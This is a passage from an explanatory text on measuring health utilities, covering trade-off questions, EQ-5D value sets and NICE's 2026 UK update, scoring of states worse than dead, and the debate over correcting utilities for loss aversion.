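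Wakker and Deneffe's remedy is to recheck the same steps with different reference outcomes. If a person accepts a fall from 2 years to none under disease 1 in return for the step from 6 years to x₁ under disease 2, the same fall should also be worth the steps from x₁ to x₂ and from x₂ to x₃. The investigator can also check two steps at a time, or start at the top and work down. When an answer does not fit, the investigator shows the person the conflict and asks them to reconsider. This works in a consultation with one patient, but in a survey of thousands it would add more questions to a task that is already demanding.

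The investigator also can't fix the top of the scale in advance, because the chain starts at a set point but ends wherever the person's answers lead. In the life-duration experiment, four people could not complete the fourth step because no length of life was enough for them. Smaller steps would have avoided this, but Wakker and Deneffe wanted to cover much of a young adult's expected lifetime, because almost any utility curve looks straight over short spans. Working down from the top fixes the upper end of the scale but leaves the lower end open. An investigator who needs a score for a particular outcome, such as a given illness, may also find that it falls between two steps, or that no outcome is suitable as the next step.

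Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how badly people distort probabilities when both options are risky. Neither the Murcia experiment nor Andreoni and Sprenger's included trade-off questions, but both found that expected utility described choices between two gambles fairly well. If that is right, McCord and de Neufville's lottery equivalents remove most of the distortion with questions that are easier to design and do not depend on earlier answers. The trade-off method still has a clear advantage when nobody can state the probabilities, as with a patient who has two possible diagnoses or an investor waiting for an election.

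## Health states scored between death and full health: the EQ-5D value sets

The question that health agencies rely on most to score states of health asks people how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. The answers go into scoring systems for the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that many countries use when they decide which treatments to fund. Because the question involves no gamble, it avoids the distorted probabilities of gamble questions, but it raises a new problem because some people consider certain states worse than being dead, which puts those states below zero on the scale.

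### A five-digit code and its value

The EQ-5D asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the original version, from 1990, a person picks one of three levels for each, and the five answers form a code. The code 11111 means no problems. Someone with the code 21232 has some problems walking about, none with self-care, some with usual activities, a lot of pain and some anxiety. Three levels on five dimensions give 243 states. A five-level version, introduced in 2009, has 3,125.

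An EQ-5D code only describes a person's health. To turn it into a utility, an analyst needs a value set, a formula fitted to the answers of a sample of the public. On the utility scale, being dead scores 0 and full health scores 1. Researchers cannot ask the public about every state, so Dolan (1997), in *Modelling valuations for health states*, used direct answers about 42 of the 243 states to estimate the rest. In the simplest value sets, each problem subtracts a fixed amount from 1.

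Analysts then multiply the utility of a state by the number of years spent in it to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Five years at 0.8 make 4 QALYs, the same as four years in full health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to fund, divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it brings, as NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains. Suppose a drug costs £12,000 more than existing care and raises a patient's utility from 0.6 to 0.8 for two years. It adds 0.4 QALYs, at £30,000 per QALY. NICE recently raised the range it uses for judging medicines to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, so this drug would have a fair chance of being recommended.

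### Why dead scores 0

A QALY calculation stops summing when the patient dies, so a year of being dead adds nothing. This implicitly sets the value of being dead to 0. The usual normalisation, which gives 0 to the worst state and 1 to the best, therefore does not work for QALYs.

Rescaling utilities so that the worst state scores 0 can reverse the ranking of two treatments. Suppose the worst state has a utility of −0.691. A treatment that gives one patient two more years of life in a state worth 0.2 gains 0.4 QALYs. A second treatment, which raises another patient from 0.5 to 0.75 for two years, gains 0.5 QALYs and so ranks higher. Adding 0.691 to every utility and dividing by 1.691 moves the worst state to 0. The state worth 0.2 is then worth 0.53, so the first treatment gains 1.05 QALYs, while the second gains only 0.30.

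The reversal happens because the treatments differ in how long the patient is alive, and the shift adds a constant to every year of life but nothing to the years after death. It is consistent with the rule that moving the zero of a utility scale cannot change which of two gambles has the higher expected utility. If the analyst also scored each year after death at 0.41, the value the rescaling gives to being dead, the original order would return.

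One QALY is one year in full health, so full health sets the unit. Scoring dead as 0 and full health as 1 for everyone assumes that the distance between the two is the same for each person. Without that assumption, the average of many people's answers has no clear meaning. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Vasan Thakumar, 2026) acknowledges that recent critics have questioned whether surveys of this kind can support the assumption.

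### Trading years for health

In a time trade-off, the interviewer describes two lives. Life B lasts ten years in the health state being valued. Life A is shorter but in full health. The interviewer changes the length of Life A until the person finds the two equally good.

The first choice is commonly between ten healthy years and ten years in the impaired state. Anyone who prefers the impaired state here has probably misunderstood the task. The next choice may be between the impaired state and immediate death, and after that the interviewer moves the number of healthy years up or down. Wiedermann and Frick (2014), in *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, give the example of frequent headaches. If a person finds ten years with the headaches as good as seven healthy years, and u is the utility of living with them, then

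10 × u = 7 × 1, so u = 0.7.

This calculation assumes that later years count as much as earlier ones. People who value later years less, as Wakker and Deneffe's participants did, lose less than 30% of the value of ten years when they give up the last three, so 0.7 would be too low for them. The calculation also assumes that a state is equally bad per year however long it lasts, but a person might put up with severe pain for six months and still prefer death to ten years of it.

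As with gambles, the form of the question affects the answers. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) report in *Time trade-off*, a review of the method's variants, that utilities are usually much lower if the interviewer fixes the number of healthy years and asks how many impaired years would be equally good. Answers also change with the time horizon and the first number offered, and a standard gamble generally gives a different utility for the same state.

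### States worse than dead

Life A cannot be shorter than zero years, so the ordinary question never produces a utility below 0. Interviewers in the 1993 British Measurement and Valuation of Health study therefore had a second question ready. NICE used the three-level value set from this study for more than two decades. According to *A comparison of European, Polish, Slovenian and British EQ-5D-3L value sets*, the study had complete data from 2,997 people, who each valued 13 states.

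The interviewer first asked whether the person would rather live in the state for ten years or die immediately. Someone who chose to die then got a different pair of options. One was still immediate death. The other was a ten-year life that combined some time in the bad state with x years in full health. The interviewer raised or lowered x until the person was indifferent. Immediate death is worth 0, so at that point

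(10 − x) × u + x × 1 = 0, so u = −x / (10 − x).

A state has a utility of −1 if five healthy years make up for five years in it, and −9 if it takes nine healthy years to make up for one. The ratio of healthy time to time in the state grows very quickly as the time in the state shrinks, and in practice only the smallest time step on offer limits it. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* used the same question with three-month steps, so its lowest possible value was −39, for someone who needed nine years and nine months of health to accept three months in the state. With one-month steps, it would have been −119.

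Utilities cannot exceed 1, so a single answer of −39 cancels 39 answers of "as good as full health". Researchers in Britain and most who followed them avoided this by replacing each negative value v with v/(1 − v), which can never fall below −1. When v = −x/(10 − x), this expression equals −x/10, which is the share of the ten years that had to be healthy, with a minus sign in front.

There is a case for rescaling the negative values. Someone who asks for 9.75 healthy years instead of 9.5 gets a raw utility of −39 instead of −19, and a three-month difference in an answer is unlikely to mean that the state is twice as bad. But the rescaled value no longer matches the trade that the person accepted. A state in which each bad year cancels one good year should score −1, but it now scores −0.5. Only the positive values still follow the equation, so a distance of 0.5 below zero means something different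 from a distance of 0.5 above it.

Other rules also keep scores at or above −1. *Population preference values for health states in relapsed or refractory B-precursor acute lymphoblastic leukemia in the United Kingdom* replaced every value below −1 with −1. A linear rule divides every negative value by 39. The table applies the three rules to the same answers.

| Healthy years needed, out of ten | Raw value | v/(1 − v) | Cut off at −1 | Divided by 39 |
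|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.50 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 9 | −9 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.23 |
| 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose five people value one state at 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, −1 and −39. The raw average is −7.76. It becomes −0.06 with the British rule, −0.16 with the cut-off and +0.03 with the linear rule. The same five answers can therefore place the state above or below being dead, depending on which rule the analyst chooses after the interviews. The median is 0.2 in every case, but it ignores how strongly the two people who gave the lowest values feel.

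### A task with its own floor

In *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013) wanted negative values that needed no such rescaling. They built on an earlier idea called lead time, in which the interviewer adds healthy years to the start of both lives so that people have more time to give up.

The EuroQol Group, which develops the EQ-5D, had first tried lead time for every state, mild or severe. It ran one study with about 400 people in each of four countries and an online study with 6,222 people in the Netherlands. The results were poor. People gave up more time when the lead time was longer, and many used up all of it even for states that were clearly not severe. Many answers were exactly 0, which rated a wide range of illnesses as equal to being dead. The median online participant spent 17 seconds on each state.

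The composite task uses lead time only where it is needed. Everyone starts with the ordinary question. If a person gives up all ten years of Life A, the interviewer adds ten healthy years to each life. Life B is now ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state, and Life A is x years in full health, starting from ten. At the point of indifference,

x = 10 + 10 × u, so u = (x − 10)/10.

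A person who would accept six healthy years instead of Life B (ten good years followed by ten bad ones) gives the state a utility of −0.4, because the ten bad years cancel four of the good ones. The lowest possible answer is x = 0, from someone who considers dying immediately as good as Life B. That answer gives a utility of −1, and the task cannot record anything lower.

Janssen and colleagues tested the task in Rotterdam with 121 people, who each valued ten states in face-to-face interviews. Average values ranged from 0.946 for slight problems with walking to −0.104 for 53555, the most severe state in the set. Almost everyone said the instructions were clear, but 60% found it hard to settle on the exact point where the two lives were equal. The median time per state rose to 68 seconds.

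The composite task improves on squeezing because it applies the same rule to positive and negative utilities, so −0.4 is as far from dead as 0.4 is. But it also assumes that the bad years are equally bad whatever came before them. Someone who wanted ten good years to see their children grow up, and cared much less about what followed, would violate this assumption.

The floor is still arbitrary. With a lead time of L years and t years in the bad state, the lowest possible utility is −L/t. The composite task stops at −1 because its designers chose ten years for both. The earlier four-country study used ten healthy years and five bad ones, so its floor was −2. In that study, 11% of the people who valued 53555 went below −1. If 11% of people are recorded at −1 but would all have answered −2, the true average is lower by 0.11, enough to double the Rotterdam average for the state. But people also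 traded more when they had more time to trade, so some of those low answers may have been a response to the extra time, and lowering the floor would not reveal a true minimum.

Analysts can instead treat an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower". They use a Tobit model, which assumes that the underlying utilities follow a bell curve and estimates its centre. This reasonably lowers the average, but how much depends on the assumed shape of the curve below −1, where respondents could not give answers.

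The floor matters much less for ordinary illness. In *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, Stainer, Morgan and colleagues (2026) used the composite task for a disease that makes the skin blister and tear. Even when wounds covered at least a quarter of the body, the average utility was 0.54.

### Slovenia's scale for children

Time trade-off interviews are slow and need trained interviewers, while people can make a simple choice between two health states online. Prevolnik Rupel and Ogorevc (2021), in *EQ-5D-Y Value Set for Slovenia*, combined the two methods to produce the first value set in any country for the children's version of the EQ-5D, which has the same five dimensions as the adult version, with three levels each. Earlier researchers had scored children with an adult value set and obtained utilities below zero for some who were well enough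 to be at school.

In the online part, 1,074 adults each imagined a ten-year-old child and chose the better of two health states fifteen times. Prevolnik Rupel and Ogorevc analysed the choices with a random utility model in which the weight of each problem can vary from person to person. The model gives each problem a score, and the scores for the worst level of the five dimensions add up to 11.421, so the worst state, 33333, lies 11.421 units below full health. The unit is the size of the random error in people's choices. No one had compared any state with being dead, so dead could lie anywhere on this scale or below 33333.

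To supply the missing point, a second group of 202 adults valued ten states for a ten-year-old with the composite task. The estimated average for 33333 was −0.691, so the distance from full health to the worst state is 1 + 0.691 = 1.691 on the QALY scale. The same distance is 11.421 on the choice scale, so each unit on that scale equals 1.691/11.421, or about 0.148, on the QALY scale. Multiplying every score by this number gives the value set.

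| Dimension | Score from choices, worst level | Subtract for worst level | Subtract for middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain or discomfort | 3.126 | 0.463 | 0.162 |
| Anxiety or depression | 2.565 | 0.380 | 0.117 |
| Usual activities | 2.177 | 0.322 | 0.106 |
| Mobility | 2.062 | 0.305 | 0.083 |
| Self-care | 1.491 | 0.221 | 0.046 |

The five worst-level amounts sum correctly:

1 − (0.463 + 0.380 + 0.322 + 0.305 + 0.221) = 1 − 1.691 = −0.691.

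The child with the code 21232 loses 0.083 for mobility, 0.106 for usual activities, 0.463 for pain and 0.117 for anxiety, which leaves a utility of 0.231. Of the 243 states, 50 have a utility below zero.

Every value on this scale except those of full health and dead depends on the interview value for one state, 33333. If the interviews had put that state at −0.5, each amount in the last two columns would be 11% smaller. Curing the child in state 21232 would gain 0.68 QALYs a year instead of 0.77, and keeping the child alive for an extra year without a cure would gain 0.32 instead of 0.23. The online choices determine how pain compares with anxiety, but how either compares with staying alive depends on the interview value.

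A sample of 202 people is small for this purpose, and this one was also unusual. Everyone lived in one region of Slovenia, 58% were under 30, and only three were 70 or older. Prevolnik Rupel and Ogorevc weighted the answers by age, so those three people represented about a sixth of the adult population. The researchers accept that a more balanced sample could have produced a different anchor.

Adults may also be unwilling to shorten a child's life, even in an imaginary exercise. *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors for latent scale EQ-5D-Y values* offers this as a possible reason why a German study got higher time trade-off values when people imagined a child than when they imagined themselves. If so, −0.691 is too high, and the whole value set understates how bad these states are. Another study had found lower values for the child using direct rating, which did not involve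 giving up years. The Slovenian team also followed an international protocol in which, according to *Valuing EQ-5D-Y*, the interviews specify ten years in each state but the online choices give no duration, so the two groups may not have been imagining the same thing.

### The new British values

The five-level questionnaire was available for well over a decade before Britain had a value set for it that NICE would accept. Researchers published a value set for England in 2018, based on 996 people. An independent review then criticised how interviewers had conducted some of the time trade-offs and how the analysts had handled illogical answers. The criticism is still disputed, but NICE declined to use the set and told companies to convert five-level answers into three-level ones and score them with the values from 1993.

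The replacement comes from Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. Interviewers questioned 1,200 adults across the four nations of the UK between January and September 2023, mostly by video call. Each participant valued ten states with the composite task, and together they covered 102 of the 3,125 states. The researchers excluded answers that participants marked as ones they would reconsider, and used a Tobit model to estimate values for the remaining states. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, lists as a limitation that no single model could account for every feature of the data.

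NICE adopted the new set on 27 August 2026. It now applies to all of NICE's standard analyses for adults, and analysts who have only three-level data must convert them to the new values. In its April consultation, NICE said it would not reopen existing recommendations just because the values had changed.

Cheng and colleagues used the different value sets to score the answers of 7,169 adults from a 2017 health survey in England. For the oldest set, they first converted the five-level answers to three levels, as NICE used to require.

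| | UK three-level | England five-level | UK five-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the worst state | −0.594 | −0.285 | −0.567 |
| Average utility of adults in the 2017 survey | 0.833 | 0.885 | 0.891 |
| Share of adults below zero | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The two five-level sets differ by 0.28 on the worst state, but their average scores in a general survey differ by only 0.006 because hardly any respondents are near the bottom of the scale. The gap is wider among people who called their health very bad, who averaged 0.313 with the English values and 0.243 with the British ones.

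The old and new British value sets give the worst state nearly the same value. This is partly coincidence, since one figure comes from compressed answers and the other from a task that limits how low a value can go, plus a statistical correction. Between the worst state and full health, the new values are higher and closer together. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary from the Office of Health Economics in London, places most of this narrowing among mild and moderate states, where most patients in clinical trials are. Pain still has the most weight of any dimension, but anxiety or depression and usual activities now have more relative weight than before, and mobility and self-care have less.

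Higher utilities for states between death and full health favour treatments that prolong life in those states over treatments that only improve quality of life. Suppose the same state has a utility of 0.60 in one value set and 0.75 in another. With the second set, an extra year of life in that state gains 0.75 QALYs instead of 0.60. Restoring someone from that state to full health for a year gains 0.25 QALYs instead of 0.40, a fall of more than a third.

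A study that NICE commissioned found this pattern in 39 past decisions about medicines. The figures are medians.

| Type of medicine | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, longer life | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, no effect on length of life | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The last group included treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. A drug in this group that used to cost £24,000 per QALY would now cost about £38,000, moving from below NICE's range to above it. This estimate is based on only 11 results, and NICE notes that most of these treatments brought very small gains to begin with, so a modest price cut could offset much of the change. ISPOR's *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, which summarises the same study, adds that utilities rose most for the more severe states.

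The drug industry is more worried. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* is by Lamb (2026), writing for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry. The association examined 71 past appraisals and found the same split. Lamb warns that patients could lose access to some medicines and wants NICE to step in if that happens. NICE names people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis among those who may do worse. It plans to brief its committees about these groups and to rely on the flexibility its rules already allow.

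A loss for some patients does not show that the new values are wrong. If the public really minds moderate illness less than the 1993 figures implied, the old set overvalued its relief. But the questionnaire, the interview task and the statistical model all changed along with the public, so nobody can say how much of the shift reflects a change in preferences. NICE's strongest evidence on this point comes from studies abroad, which found substantial changes over time when they compared older and newer value sets. Replacing the old set still looks right, since its data were more than thirty years old and the rule that produced its negative values was poorly justified. The claim that the new figures are more accurate is less well supported, because no independent measure exists to check them against.

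OHE also objects that people answer time trade-off questions about their own lives, but NICE uses the answers to allocate a shared budget. When researchers ask the public directly how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many put improving quality of life ahead of extending life, whereas the new value set shifts decisions towards extending life.

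## Correcting health utilities for loss aversion: the Rotterdam experiment

The standard gamble usually gives a health state a higher utility than the time trade-off does, and prospect theory offers reasons for the difference. A health agency that distrusts the answers could correct them without changing its questions. If researchers can measure each person's loss aversion and distortion of probabilities, they can calculate the utilities behind that person's answers. A team in Rotterdam did this in 2019 and found that the two methods then agreed, though on surprisingly low values.

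### Describing with one theory and advising with another

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed this correction for advisers who have to recommend a decision. Their method assumes that people ought to choose by expected utility, but that prospect theory better describes how they answer questions. The adviser fits prospect theory to the client's answers to estimate a utility function, probability weights and a degree of loss aversion. The adviser then uses only the utility function to recommend the option with the highest expected utility. The correction is for cases where nobody can go through the conflicting answers with the client.

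For a standard gamble, the correction takes one line of algebra. Let U be the unknown utility of living with an illness, with death at 0 and full health at 1, and suppose that the person accepts a chance p of full health, with death otherwise, as equally good. Assume also that they take the sure outcome, life with the illness, as their reference point. The gamble then offers a gain of 1 − U or a loss of U, and the loss counts λ times. People may distort the chance of a gain differently from the chance of a loss, so Bleichrodt and colleagues, in their Murcia study, use two weighting functions, w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses. At the point of indifference,

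w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U,

so U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)).

Someone who answers 0.75, counts losses double and does not distort probabilities has a corrected utility of 0.75 / (0.75 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.6. At this utility the gamble's gain and loss balance, because a 0.75 chance of gaining 0.4 adds 0.3 and a 0.25 chance of losing 0.6, counted twice, subtracts 0.3. Probability weighting lowers the utility further. With Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 estimates for both weighting functions and for loss aversion, the same answer gives 0.46.

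The time trade-off needs a correction for loss aversion too, because it asks people to give up years. If ten years with the illness is the reference point, then T healthy years bring a gain of 1 − U in each of those years and a loss of 10 − T years worth U each. Balancing the two, with the loss counted λ times, gives

U = T / (T + λ × (10 − T)).

Someone who accepts seven healthy years and counts losses double has a corrected utility of 7/13, or 0.54, instead of 0.7. This calculation treats every year as equally valuable. The full correction replaces the numbers of years with their utilities.

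### Four stages of questions

For *QALYs without bias?* (2019), Lipman, Brouwer and Attema recruited 99 business students, who sat in cubicles for about 55 minutes and received course credits. Each student imagined living in perfect health until 50 and then having a disease for a further 20 years. They valued three health states from the five-level EQ-5D using both time trade-off and standard gamble. The mildest, 21211, means slight problems with walking and usual activities, and no other problems. The researchers chose fairly mild states so that few people would prefer death. Two students refused to give up any years, which left 97 for the analysis.

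The rest of the session measured each student's departures from expected utility, in four stages. The students now took living to 70 in full health as their starting point and chose between medicines that might add years or take them away.

The first stage connected gains to losses. *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* (Hoogenboom and Lipman, 2025), which used a shortened version of the method, illustrates how this works. Suppose a person finds an even chance of 5 more years or 3 fewer as good as no change. To them, an even chance of losing 3 years or nothing is as bad as losing 1 year for certain, and an even chance of gaining 5 years or nothing is as good as gaining 2 for certain. The gain of 5 and the loss of 3 balanced in the first answer, so the sure gain of 2 and the sure loss of 1 must balance too, and λ is 2. Any distortion of the even chance cancels out, because it affects the first answer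 in the same way as the other two.

In the second and third stages, the researchers used Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method to find equal steps in utility, first for years gained and then for years lost. In the fourth stage, they asked for certainty equivalents of gambles with chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, separately for gains and losses. They could then draw each student's utility and weighting curves through the measured points without assuming a formula for either.

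The median student had a λ of 2. Seventy of the 97 were loss averse, 15 were neutral and 12 gave gains more weight than losses. Most students overweighted small chances and underweighted large ones, but by much less than the 1992 estimates imply.

Each cell of the table shows the average utility from the time trade-off, then the average from the standard gamble. For the last column, Lipman and colleagues fitted standard formulas, including the 1992 formula for probability weights, to each student's answers.

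| Health state | Uncorrected | Corrected with measured curves | Corrected with fitted formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 | 0.665 and 0.750 | 0.492 and 0.506 | 0.496 and 0.598 |
| 31221 | 0.605 and 0.706 | 0.442 and 0.456 | 0.449 and 0.558 |
| 32341 | 0.390 and 0.518 | 0.279 and 0.319 | 0.295 and 0.387 |

Correcting with the measured curves left no significant difference between the methods for any of the three states, but with the fitted formulas the difference remained significant for all three. A team that had planned to use only the standard formula would therefore have had to report that the correction failed. The two corrections give almost the same time trade-off values, so the discrepancy comes from the probability weights. For the mildest state, switching between the measured curves and the fitted formulas changes the standard gamble value by 0.092, using the same students' answers.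 That is more than the original gap of 0.085 between the methods.

The answers were also noisy. Twenty-nine students valued one health state below another that was no better on any dimension. Excluding these students did not change the main results. When Lipman and colleagues repeated some of the trade-off questions, the average answers differed significantly from the originals. They also simulated how early mistakes would affect later answers. The gap stayed insignificant in all 1,000 runs for the two milder states and in over 70% of runs for the worst one.

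### Agreement at any degree of loss aversion

The agreement between the two corrected methods is almost no evidence that the correction for loss aversion is the right size, so it doesn't establish that the corrected values are the students' real utilities. Each corrected utility U can be expressed as the ratio U / (1 − U). For the standard gamble, this ratio is w⁺(p) / w⁻(1 − p), divided by λ. For the time trade-off, it is T / (10 − T), or the equivalent with utilities in place of years, also divided by λ. Because the same λ divides both ratios, if one person's two corrected answers match, they would match with any other λ.

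Suppose a student who does not distort probabilities and values all years equally answers 0.75 to the standard gamble and accepts 15 healthy years instead of 20 with the illness. Without correction, both methods give a utility of 0.75. Both give 0.6 with a λ of 2 and 0.43 with a λ of 4. The methods agree exactly in all three cases, although at most one of the three values can be right.

The Rotterdam data fit this reasoning. When Lipman and colleagues corrected for loss aversion alone, the time trade-off and standard gamble values for the mildest state fell to 0.537 and 0.630, a slightly wider gap than before. When they made only the other corrections, the values were 0.611 and 0.643. Most of the agreement on this state therefore came from correcting the curves for years and probabilities, while much of the fall in its value came from correcting for loss aversion. For the most severe state,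 the other corrections still left a gap of 0.095, so correcting for loss aversion did help bring the averages together. But some of that improvement occurred only because the formula compresses differences in the lower part of the scale.

Both methods also assume that people take the life with the illness as their reference point, which may be wrong. Lipman and colleagues note that neither formula is valid if people start from the years in full health instead, and that some earlier subjects did so in standard gambles. They also measured λ using living to 70 in full health as the reference point, then applied it to answers about living to 70 with an illness. Nobody has shown that loss aversion is the same for both.

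The Dutch national value for the mildest state is 0.876. The students' uncorrected time trade-off value was already 0.21 lower, and the correction reduced it further to 0.492. Lipman and colleagues attribute the 0.21 difference partly to the students being young and healthy and partly to differences in method. The national value doesn't prove the corrected one wrong, since it would itself be too high if loss aversion inflates people's answers. Still, 0.492 is hard to believe, because it means that a year with slight trouble walking and slight trouble with daily activities is worth less than half a year in full health.

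The correction would greatly affect funding. An extra year of life in this state would bring 0.492 QALYs instead of 0.665, while curing it for a year would bring 0.508 instead of 0.335. NICE's new value set shifted values in the opposite direction. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *The corrective approach*, argue that economic evaluations should use corrected values once valid ones exist, but that unresolved problems limit their relevance to policy for now.

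### Asking people which number is theirs

Later studies have looked for evidence that does not depend on the correction formulas. In *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) interviewed 150 members of the Dutch public and then invited them to reconsider their own utilities. The correction generally lowered the utilities, and so did the participants' own adjustments. This is some reason to think that uncorrected time trade-off values are too high, but it does not show that the correction is the right size.

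That study also included states worse than dead, where the reference point matters even more. Suppose a person's answer to the composite task gives a state a value of −0.4. If their reference point is the whole twenty-year life, the correction for loss aversion does not change this value. If it is only the ten healthy years at the start, the correction multiplies the value by λ, so with a λ of 2 it becomes −0.8, and the lowest possible value falls from −1 to −2. Lipman and colleagues had no evidence on which reference point people use, so they calculated the values under both.

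Richelshagen, Senn and colleagues (2023), in *The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off*, interviewed 66 students in Germany. They explained what a QALY is, showed each student a corrected and an uncorrected value for a health state, and asked which the student preferred. A majority preferred the uncorrected value for each of the three states, but the majority was statistically significant only for the mildest, 21211. The students then marked their own value on a line from death to full health.

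| Health state | Uncorrected | Corrected | Students' own mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 | 0.809 | 0.587 | 0.797 |
| 31231 | 0.733 | 0.481 | 0.631 |
| 33342 | 0.459 | 0.249 | 0.380 |

On average the students lowered their values, as the theory predicts, but their final values were closer to their original ones than to the corrected ones. This is decent evidence that the method corrects too much, at least in this form. The estimate of loss aversion may be part of the problem. These students had a median λ of 3.8, almost twice the figure in Rotterdam. Leaving aside the curvature of utility, a time trade-off answer of 0.8 becomes 0.67 with a λ of 2 but 0.51 with a λ of 3.8, so the result depends heavily on a quantity that the researchers inferred from three questions.

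The test has weaknesses. Students who had just seen two numbers may have anchored on one of them, and a mark on a line is only a direct rating. Richelshagen and colleagues also assumed that everyone has the same curve for years of life, and some participants had trouble understanding the tasks. But unlike a comparison between two corrected methods, the test at least checks whether the corrected number means anything to the person it describes.

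In the latest application, Hoogenboom and Lipman tested whether loss aversion explains why adults tend to give higher time trade-off values for a child than for themselves. They interviewed 100 British adults by video and measured their loss aversion both for themselves and for a child. A slight majority were more loss averse for the child. Correcting for this should have brought the two sets of values closer together, but it considerably increased both the difference and the spread of the answers. The formula for states worse than dead may be partly responsible, since it multiplies negative values by a λ that varies from person to person. Hoogenboom and Lipman conclude that it remains unclear whether to recommend the correction for children's values. They point to another study in which the difference disappeared after a correction for how people value later years.

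### Is loss aversion a mistake?

Even if researchers could measure λ perfectly, it would still be unclear whether they should remove its effect, because doing so could either correct a bias or overrule the patient. In the earlier example, the patient's standard gamble gave the illness a utility of 0.8, so the drug scored 0.90 and the operation 0.88. If this patient weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the corrected utility of the illness is 0.67. The drug then scores 0.83 and the operation still scores 0.88, so the doctor should recommend the operation. But if the patient chose directly, with the same loss aversion and life with the illness as the reference point, they would take the drug.

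Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the whole approach. They take the term "preference purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman and use it to mean treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have found the faults, but nobody has described how the inner agent would reason its way to consistent preferences.

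One of their examples is a well-known experiment with coffee mugs. Students who already had a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems irrational to value a mug at more than double because you have owned it for a few minutes, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Setting λ to 1 assumes that people's true values are the ones they express when they have nothing to lose, which needs an argument.

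Infante and colleagues make a similar point about probability weights, explicitly criticising Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker. If a person told of a 1% chance gives it too much weight, it is unclear what error they have made, because they would presumably still say the chance is 1% if asked. They choose as if they held a false belief that they do not hold. Expected utility roughly predicts people's choices about money, but this does not show that people reason by calculating expected utilities and make mistakes in the calculation.

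Some people do change their minds when they see that their preferences conflict. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, preferred a sure $500,000 to a gamble that would probably pay the same, might pay $2,500,000, and had a 1% chance of paying nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violate independence. Savage then considered a third choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain sum, and reversed his second preference to match. He felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he trusted his feelings about one of the three choices more than those about the others. He was entitled to do that, but another person could reflect just as carefully and resolve the conflict the other way.

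Hausman defends purification but not this particular method, which he calls question-begging. He imagines a person who cares about health and appearance but sometimes gorges on sweet things and deeply regrets it afterwards. Hausman argues that we can say this person would really prefer fruit to cake by using ordinary facts about what matters most to them, without positing an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, reply that the same person may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. They regret the cake when they look in the mirror, but in the cafeteria they would regret having to settle for fruit. Treating only the first regret as genuine already assumes that the person thinks clearly in front of the mirror and not in the cafeteria.

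Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers a way to keep purification without the inner agent. Rationality can mean reasoning by the right process, or only that a person's attitudes are consistent with each other. In the second sense, purified preferences are the ones a person would have if theirs were consistent, and no hidden reasoner has to produce them. This answers the psychological objection fairly well, but it doesn't settle the patient's case, because the patient could become consistent at either 0.8 or 0.67.

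Infante and colleagues accept a more modest defence. A doctor who must decide for an unconscious patient needs one set of numbers, but the patient's survey answers on file may conflict. The doctor can adjust them to fit expected utility without claiming to have found what the patient truly wanted, much as a statistician assigns a single address to someone with two homes. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker admitted that the existence of true preferences is controversial. The Rotterdam team is similarly careful, using "bias" for any departure from the standard models without calling loss aversion irrational. An agency that adopted the corrected values would still need a reason to prefer them.

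That reason seems stronger for a national value set than for a patient. Most people who answer these surveys do not have the illness, and the ten years they hesitate to give up are ones an interviewer has just described to them. The values change if the interviewer fixes the healthy years instead. Removing this effect of the wording does not dismiss anything respondents care about, although the experiments so far do not show how much to remove. A patient who has the illness would be giving up years they actually expect to live, and perhaps a doctor should respect their reluctance. When the patient can talk, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker also prefer that the doctor discuss the conflict with them rather than correct it on paper.

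## Choosing which questions to ask a patient: the prenatal testing program

A doctor has time to ask only a few questions about a patient's preferences, and some questions help much more than others in choosing a treatment. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) designed a program that chooses each question based on the answers so far, for women deciding whether to have a prenatal test for Down's syndrome. A full utility scale for this decision has more than 70 entries, but in tests the program needed between two and nine yes/no questions on average.

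### Why part of the scale is enough

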